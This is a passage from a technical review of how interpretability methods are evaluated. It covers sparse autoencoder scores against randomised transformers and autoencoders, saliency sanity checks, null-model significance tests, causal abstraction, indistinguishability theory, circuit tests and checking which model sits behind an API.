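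An average score hides this difference. Suppose a randomised transformer has 100 single-token features that each score 0.90, while a trained one has 50 single-token features that each score 0.95 and 50 abstract features that each score 0.85. Both average 0.90, but a distinguisher that counted features with both high entropy and a high score would easily separate the two transformers. Heap and colleagues present their entropy measure as preliminary and don't turn it into such a distinguisher, so the advantage this distinguisher would have on new models is unknown.

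### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question. They always used a trained transformer and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead.

| | Heap and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Trained or randomised | Always trained |
| Autoencoder | Always fully trained | Fully trained or partly random |
| What a difference in score would show | The score responds to what the transformer learned | The score responds to what the autoencoder learned |

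A score could succeed at one of these games and fail at the other. The partly random autoencoders produced features with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A trained transformer's activations contain information about such concepts, and even a poor autoencoder can capture some of it. A count of abstract features might therefore separate trained from randomised transformers but still be high for a partly random autoencoder.

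Before turning to a real transformer, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. They counted a feature as recovered if the autoencoder had a direction close to it. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at a time.

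In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, which helps to explain how an autoencoder can miss most features and still reconstruct the activations well. This explanation doesn't apply to the simpler version, where all features were equally common, so the autoencoders there must have found other combinations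 of directions that add up to roughly the right activations.

These experiments show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the correct features, since designs with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in how many features they recovered. The 7 to 9% recovery rate may not hold for a real transformer, where nobody has a correct list of features to check against. TopK's lead on artificial data also disappeared on real activations.

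### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

The main experiments used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, and autoencoders with 73,728 features each. Korznikov and colleagues built three partly random autoencoders as baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which texts activate a feature, and learns only thresholds and directions. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

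They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the feature that best matches a concept, such as a profession, and measures how accurately a probe can predict the concept from that feature alone. In causal editing, the experimenter tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, after some feature strengths are transferred from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the transformer should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

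The headline results are 0.87 for a baseline against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, no single baseline achieved all three. The results for BatchTopK were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
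| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder did well at editing and the frozen decoder at probing. On interpretability, the soft-frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. For these results, Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the overall spread of real activations, so the directions weren't purely random. With uniformly random directions, the frozen decoder's probing score was 0.669.

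The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can move a decoder direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with any other direction while keeping its similarity to its random start at 0.8. The encoder is also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These losses are small, so the objection weakens their result but does not refute it.

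The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, not zero. One frozen autoencoder on another model, Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for a fully trained one. All the editing scores on Llama, and on a later layer of Gemma, are between 0.48 and 0.54. The baselines probably match full training there because neither can edit much. In the middle of Gemma, full training scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 above and the frozen decoder 0.05 above.

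For one sparsity setting, with about 160 features active at a time, Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder with three random seeds and tested whether full training did better than each baseline. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The scores can therefore often distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a partly random one, but the gap is sometimes so small that a good score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the baselines for every new design and interpreting the gap separately for each score. They state that they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves.

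### What a randomised network still contains

An early version of the paper by Heap and colleagues, titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, caused some alarm. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people blamed the evaluation. One said that single-token features are the easiest to score, because a language model only has to check for the token. Another was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. The final title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also attributes the problem to the metrics.

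The activations of randomised networks also contain real structure for the autoencoder to find. Suppose the activations going into a layer are x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder may still recover z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a small random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open how much each effect contributes to their results.

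Much of this structure comes from the text itself. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated. An autoencoder may devote hundreds of features to segments of the curve, and each may look meaningful although the model never uses the curve. In another example, a model handles colour and shape separately. The autoencoder needs only one feature at a time if it combines them, so it learns "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", which would all be easy to describe.

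Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. The forum post *stefanhex s shortform* added a simple clustering method to a published graph of autoencoder performance. The method replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster, but still scored 72 to 87% on the graph's reconstruction measure. Much of what an autoencoder reconstructs may therefore come from clusters in the data.

These explanations only partly justify the scores. If a randomised transformer contains simple token features, the autoencoder should find them and the language model should score them highly. But high scores then can't serve as evidence that an autoencoder has revealed what a trained transformer learned. One commenter on the Apollo post, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, suggested changing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. The post's authors agreed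 that this gives some evidence that a feature matters, but asked how anyone would tell a true feature of the model from one that points in a similar direction. Probes, saliency maps and causal methods face related problems.

A weak score also doesn't show that the features are absent, because a metric can miss differences that exist. The case against autoencoders has to come from other evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work in which only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained the same autoencoder from a different random seed. It also cites work in which probes that used autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations.

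### A later audit of the scores

Chanin's own study, from May 2026, tested six scores from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He first scored one autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Its interpretability score varied so little that a difference of at least 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable, so the gap of 0.02 to 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found is small but probably real. For single-feature probing, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Neither threshold accounts for the variation from retraining the autoencoder.

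Chanin then added a perfect autoencoder as a second reference, alongside the random one. He built it from the 16,384 known features of an artificial dataset and compared it with 35 autoencoders trained on that data. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 on spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting features removes a bias from a classifier. On a real transformer, some versions of this score and of a related one got worse as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin advises against using either score.

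Sparse probing did better. Its scores rose with the autoencoder's true quality, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87, but showed no such link for features the autoencoder had not learned. On the easiest tasks, however, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though their true quality varied widely. The most reliable version used 113 sets of probing tasks instead of five.

The scores were much less useful for comparing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and calculated 34 measures for each. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The automatic interpretability score was not one of the seven. He also couldn't check that score against the correct answers, because artificial activations come with no text for a language model to read.

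## Testing probes, saliency maps and causal explanations against randomised networks

The idea of comparing trained networks with randomised ones is older than sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used it to check saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input. Other researchers have since applied it to probes and causal explanations, and a recent version is a statistical test.

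### Saliency maps

A network's weights contain everything it learned in training, so a saliency map that stays the same when the weights change can't help explain what the network learned. Many saliency methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradients are w₁ and w₂. Replacing weights of 3 and −1 with random numbers therefore changes the explanation.

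The first test compared a network's original saliency map with new maps made after randomising its weights. This was done either one layer at a time, working back from the output until every weight was random, or in a single layer with the rest left alone. The second test compared the original map with one from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it had no real connection between image and label to learn. According to a technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed include guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

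Later work showed that the result depends on how the check is done. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the randomisation technique affects the result, although every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the images also matter. This is probably because almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that shows only one, whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check.

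The check is still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects in a picture, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights changed its maps a lot, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

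That conclusion goes too far. Suppose a method computes a cryptographic hash of the weights and displays it as a picture. Changing one weight would change the whole picture, so the method would easily pass the check, although the picture has nothing to do with how the network classifies images. The check measures only whether the map changes. A distinguisher that saw only one of these pictures would have practically no advantage in telling whether the network was trained, because the hashes of trained and random weights look equally random.

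### Null models and a p-value

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) begin *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with a copy of the language model BERT in which every weight is random. They recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, although the network had learned nothing. Such results are easy to catch, because the usual correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. It's harder to catch a result that is far better than guessing but no better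 than a randomised network would give.

For those cases they propose a test against null models, networks that lack the mechanism under study but otherwise resemble the trained one. The researcher applies an interpretability method to the trained network and gives the result a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

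If three of 99 null models match or beat the trained network, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The 1 added to each count is the trained network itself. If the trained network were just another null model, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100 networks, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

If a distinguisher outputs "trained" whenever p is below a threshold, that threshold therefore limits its false positive rate. Estimating its true positive rate, and so its advantage, would require many trained networks, but Méloux and colleagues used one per task.

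They list several kinds of null model, which answer different questions:

| Null model | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Would the architecture alone give this result? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on that block? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Is the information already in the embeddings? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on particular directions? |
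| Partly trained network | When in training does the result appear? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method fit arbitrary labels? |

The null model has to suit the method. For example, an ordinary linear probe does equally well on rotated activations, so rotating them would not test the probe.

### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues first tried the test on sentiment. For 1,000 sentences from film reviews, they averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict whether the review was positive. They did the same for 20 copies of BERT with random weights. The trained network's probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their results could not be distinguished from those of the randomised models at any layer. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, then at each layer at least one of the 20 random copies must have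 matched or beaten the trained network.

Randomised networks probably do so well because their random embeddings are still fixed for each word. The average over a sentence therefore carries information about which words it contains, and words like "terrible" are good predictors of sentiment. The probe can learn this link from the labels without relying on anything BERT learned in training. However, the trained network's lead over the randomised ones grew in the later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

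The second task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, using 500 sentences and again 20 randomised models. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only these layers beat the randomised models, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label. The test therefore ruled out many of the apparent discoveries. But because all the weights in the randomised models were random, the test can't show how much of the middle layers' lead comes from BERT's trained embeddings.

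The third experiment repeated part of a well-known study in which probes on language models predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 20 null models that kept the trained embeddings but had random transformer blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. (The first version of the paper gave this as 12%, which contradicted the rest of that paragraph.) After random blocks had processed the embeddings, the figure was still 38%. The trained blocks did only slightly better in the early layers, but by the last layers they led by about 25 standard deviations.

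This choice of null model changes the conclusion. When the probe is compared with guessing, the network seems to work out a map of the world from place names. The comparison with random blocks shows that much of that map is already in the embedding table and that the layers add a smaller but real improvement.

### Twenty null models and twelve layers

With 20 null models, p cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer passes the 5% threshold only if the trained network beats all 20, since a single match raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. The lead of 25 standard deviations in the third experiment therefore gets the same p-value as a narrow lead over the best null model, so the size of the lead has to be reported separately.

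Using few null models also reduces the test's power. Suppose the trained network scores higher than 99% of randomised networks. The chance that it beats all 20 in a random sample is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the test misses the difference about one time in five.

A larger problem is that the researchers tested all 12 of BERT's layers. If the trained network were just another random one, each layer would have a 1 in 21 chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 12 passes would be 44% if the layers were independent, though it is probably lower because layers of the same network tend to score well or badly together. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With 20 null models, the p-value can't go below 1/21, so no layer can meet this threshold, however large its lead.

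| Null models | Smallest possible p | Matches allowed at 5% | Chance of detecting the difference above | Layers one can test with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 | 82% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4 | over 99% | 5 |
| 239 | 0.0042 | 11 | over 99.9% | 12 |

In a revised version of the paper, Méloux and colleagues repeated all three experiments with 100 null models and reached the same conclusions. This makes the sentiment result more convincing, because at the 5% threshold at least five of the 100 must have matched or beaten the trained network at each layer. But even 100 is too few for the simple correction across 12 layers. Adding more null models would not take much compute, because they need no training. Alternatively, a researcher could put the layers on a common scale, take each network's best result across them, and do a single test. This would show whether any layer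 differs from the null models, but not which one.

### Causal explanations that fit almost any network

Probes can find information that a network never uses. Causal abstraction is meant to avoid this by intervening on the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, a field they think must avoid "just-so" stories.

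The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for a task, then checks whether interfering with the network has the same effect as interfering with the algorithm. Take the text "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave the map to", where the next word should be "Anna". An algorithm could use one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then output the other person. If the researcher replaces the variable's value with the one from a text in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm's answer changes from "Anna" to "Ben".

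To do the same to the network, the researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. A few of these numbers should correspond to the algorithm's variable. The researcher replaces them with the corresponding numbers computed from the other text, converts the list back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm.

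Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task perfectly fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
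- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the alignment map itself carries out the algorithm. Only countably many activations occur, but a single real number can take uncountably many values, so the map can encode the whole input in every number it outputs. Swapping some of these numbers usually creates a combination that no input produces. The map can convert such a combination back into any unused setting of the activations that leads to the algorithm's answer. This makes the map effectively a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting.

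The theorem doesn't cover randomised networks, because they don't solve the task, although Méloux and colleagues cite this work as proof that causal abstraction can explain them. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if one ignores rounding, but the evidence that the problem affects randomised networks comes from their experiments.

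In one experiment, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. With linear maps, the accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% even for a randomised network. A third algorithm stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still not flexible enough, so a perfect map can exist and still be hard to find.

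The other main experiment used the gift task and four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a flexible map the algorithm fitted randomised versions of all four perfectly. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before. For these two, a distinguisher that classified high-scoring networks as trained would do worse than chance.

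The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored close to perfect at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. The linear map is therefore informative by the distinguishing criterion, unlike the most flexible one. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so part of its score may come from the map having learned the task.

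Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. If a network encodes some information non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, but a map flexible enough to find it may also find information the network doesn't encode. Researchers who use probes had the same debate years earlier and never settled it. Testing on unfamiliar cases may help. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the learned map did badly on the test sentences, as one would expect if it had memorised the names.

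### Explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues call beating a randomised network "a low bar". An explanation that passes this test is unlikely to result from the architecture, the data or the method alone, but two contradictory explanations can both pass.

Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the same yes-or-no input, and the network answers "yes" if either part does. A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the network still answers correctly. A and B would each pass this test alone. A randomised network would rarely do as well, so both circuits would also beat the null models. One researcher could then report that A produces the answer and B contributes nothing, while another could report the opposite. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two circuits are equally simple.

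Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, meaning that the data don't single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues define it for interpretability by treating an explanation as a surrogate that has to answer questions about the network, such as what happens if someone switches off a given part. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

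where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error. In the example, the only question was what happens when everything outside the circuit is off, and both explanations answer it perfectly.

Further experiments can rule out explanations that fitted all the earlier results. If only A is switched off, the network still answers correctly, which contradicts the claim that B is idle. Switching off only B contradicts the claim that A is idle. Only the correct explanation, that either part is enough, fits both results. This shows the value of predictability, one of the criteria in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, because both false explanations fit the original experiment but each wrongly predicts one of the new ones.

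Méloux and colleagues attribute the ambiguity in probes and saliency maps to a lack of restrictions on the explanations allowed, which lets many different ones fit the same data. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple probes. Causal methods suffer more from redundancy and need more varied interventions. If several explanations still fit, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find.

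One objection is that these are flaws of particular methods, which better methods will fix. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. They also accept that their framework doesn't suit exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses. The harder problem is choosing interventions in practice. In the example it was obvious which parts to switch off, but in a large network a part's backup may work only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

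## Explanations that cannot be told apart from the model

Distinguishing a model from randomised networks is a weak test of understanding. A stricter test uses the explanation itself as the reference. The explanation passes if no distinguisher in an agreed class can tell it from the model with an advantage above some small tolerance ε. Complexity theorists studied such tests for decades before anyone applied them to neural networks, and their results show how complicated an explanation must be to pass and how little passing can mean.

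### Distinguishing and predicting

The oldest of these results concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into m bits that no test of limited running time can tell from truly random ones. Nobody can try every possible test, but Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that it is enough to consider tests that predict the next bit from the ones before it.

Checking a predictor's guesses is enough to make a distinguisher. In Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, a predictor that is right with probability 1/2 + ε gives a distinguisher with advantage ε. Turning a distinguisher into a predictor loses some of the advantage, and Yao apparently never published a proof of this direction. According to Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a distinguisher with advantage ε on m bits yields a predictor that is right about some bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε/m.

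The proof replaces random bits with the generator's bits one at a time. D's acceptance rate changes by ε over the m replacements, so at least one replacement changes it by ε/m or more. To predict the bit replaced at that step, a predictor sets it and all later bits to random values and runs D. If D accepts, the predictor guesses the random value it chose for that bit, and otherwise it guesses the opposite value.

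Suppose a generator outputs two random bits followed by their XOR, and D accepts any string with even parity. D accepts every output of the generator but only half of all random strings, so its advantage is 1/2. Replacing the first two bits of a random string with the generator's bits doesn't change how often D accepts, but replacing the third as well raises the rate from 1/2 to 1. D can therefore be used to predict the third bit. If the first two bits are 1 and 0, the predictor tries 0 as the third. D rejects 100, so the predictor answers 1, which is correct. The theorem guarantees a success rate of only 1/2 + 1/6, or about 67%, but in this example the predictor is always right.

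In a long string, the gain may be spread over many bits. An advantage of 0.1 on 1,000 bits guarantees a bias of only 0.0001, and detecting a bias that small takes about 100 million samples by the 1/e² rule. In *On beating the hybrid argument* (2010), Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues looked for ways to avoid this loss.

Yao's link also applies to language models. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers distinguishers that take the start of a document and the next k tokens, and classify those tokens as training text or model output. If a distinguisher has advantage α, adjusting the model to make the passages it attributes to the model less likely lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). So if a model's loss cannot be lowered by that much, no such distinguisher exists. For recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer,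 Cao and Vempala prove that a network of size about k²(s + k)/ε⁴ is enough to pass every test by a recurrent network of size s. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for that size, and its bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with k.

### A simulator for every function

A test that catches an explanation can thus be used to repair it. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that such repairs always succeed after a limited number of steps. Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as a model's probability of answering yes, and let F be any class of tests. Then there is a function h, the simulator, such that for every test f in F

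| average of g(x)f(x) − average of h(x)f(x) | ≤ ε

One of the two proofs builds h by starting with a simple guess and adding or subtracting a small multiple of a test in F whenever that test separates h from g by more than ε. Each correction brings h closer to g by at least a fixed amount, so about 1/ε² corrections are enough. If the tests are circuits with at most s logic gates, h needs on the order of s/ε² gates, however complicated g is.

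Suppose a model receives three random bits a, b and c, and answers yes if a = 1 or if b and c differ. It answers yes three quarters of the time. The allowed tests may use only one input bit and the answer. The first surrogate ignores the input and answers yes with probability 3/4, but a test that uses bit a can distinguish it from the model. The corrected surrogate always answers yes if a = 1 and otherwise answers yes with probability 1/2.

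| How often this happens | Model | First surrogate | Corrected surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| a = 1 and the answer is yes | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| b = 1 and the answer is yes | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| b and c differ and the answer is yes | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The corrected surrogate passes every test that uses one input bit, although it does not capture the role of b and c at all. The test in the last row uses two input bits and has an advantage of 1/8 against the surrogate. The one-output test, which compares an answer with the model's own, has an advantage of 1/4, equal to the surrogate's error rate.

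If the rules allow that test, the game measures only how often the explanation and the model disagree, and only near-perfect imitations pass. Weaker tests let simpler explanations pass, but also ones that miss part of the mechanism.

Trevisan and colleagues stress that the simulator h need not agree with the function g on many inputs, and that the theorem holds even if g is random. For a random yes-or-no function, the simulator can toss a coin for each new input. Since every function has a simulator, finding one doesn't show that anyone has discovered a mechanism. A simulator much smaller than the theorem guarantees is more informative.

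In general, the simulator can't be simpler than the tests. Trevisan and colleagues show that for some functions, every simulator of size s fails by a wide margin against tests only moderately larger than s. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gets around this by letting the size limit depend on the function. Every yes-or-no function then has a simulator of some size s that passes all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰ with a tolerance of 0.1. But for n-bit inputs, the guarantee allows s to be as large as n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, so it doesn't help find a short explanation.

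### Predictions compared with nature

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can check a prediction of 70% for one patient directly. The paper instead compares two sets of records, one with the real outcomes and one with outcomes drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no test in the class can tell the two sets apart with an advantage above ε.

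In their example, half of all people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient test can determine which half anyone belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2 then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong about every person. Dwork and colleagues conclude that one can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will reveal.

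They define four levels of access to the predictor. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries a test may make, and d is the number of bits that describe a person.

| Level | What a test sees besides the person and the outcome | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | about s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for that person | about s/ε² |
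| Oracle access | Predictions for any q people it chooses | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The predictor's whole program | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The O( ) hides a constant factor. In the last row, the tests may also grow with the length of the program. The jump in the predictor's size at oracle access is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues show that if a well-studied counting problem on graphs is as hard as experts believe, no general construction can keep that size polynomial in s and 1/ε. They argue from this that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm, because a list of past predictions allows only much weaker tests.

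For interpretability, the trained model takes the place of nature and the surrogate takes the place of the predictor. Publishing a surrogate gives critics its code, which is the highest level of access. By these bounds, the surrogate might have to be enormous to pass all their efficient tests.

### Testing circuits against their models

A proposed circuit is an explanation that researchers can run by switching off the rest of the model. They replace the values on the other connections with zeros, or with values the model computes on a similar text that lacks the crucial information, and compare the circuit's answers with the intact model's.

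Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the model should each be about equally likely to score higher on the task.
- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the model's scores.
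- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added, presumably useless one.

The equivalence test lets the probability that the circuit scores higher lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If D sees both scores and bets that the higher one is the model's, it could therefore be right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.2, and the circuit would still pass. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from the literature:

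| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (built by hand) | pass | pass | pass |
| Measuring the share of x's in a list (built by hand) | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Working out who received a gift | fail | fail | fail |
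| Choosing a later year (greater-than) | fail | fail | fail |

The two hand-built circuits come from transformers compiled from known programs, so their success shows that a correct circuit can pass the tests. None of the four circuits found in trained models is equivalent to its model. The two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, and the other two come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% in the gift circuit without making either less faithful, so neither circuit is minimal.

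More lenient tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones from the same model. The gift and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less informative, because removing the gift or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from a similar text.

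Passing the first two tests means only that the data did not contradict equivalence or independence, and passing is easier with few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. A circuit can also beat its random references without being minimal or the only one that works, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes about its own test.

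Later work found that the result also depends on details of the test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the gift task on variants of the sentences used to find them. One circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on sentences with two people and −0.62 on sentences with three. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs.

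The choice of replacement values also matters. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026), one choice pushed the model so far from its normal state that the test could no longer separate good circuits from bad ones. With a better choice, a circuit of 189 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) did better at the task than the intact model. A distinguisher could use these higher scores to tell the circuit from the model, so they count against the circuit under this criterion.

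*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with few connections from the start. The resulting circuits are more faithful than earlier ones of similar detail. They still fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with those from any input that, according to the explanation, should make no difference. In early experiments, a more lenient kind of replacement made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

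### Which model is behind an API?

The most practical version of the game compares two models. Many companies sell access to the same open language model through an API, which takes in text and returns the model's reply. A company can save money by running a cheaper version of the model, and customers see only the replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed that a customer can check for this by collecting replies from the API and from the published model, then testing whether they come from the same distribution.

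Their preferred test measures the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates

distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

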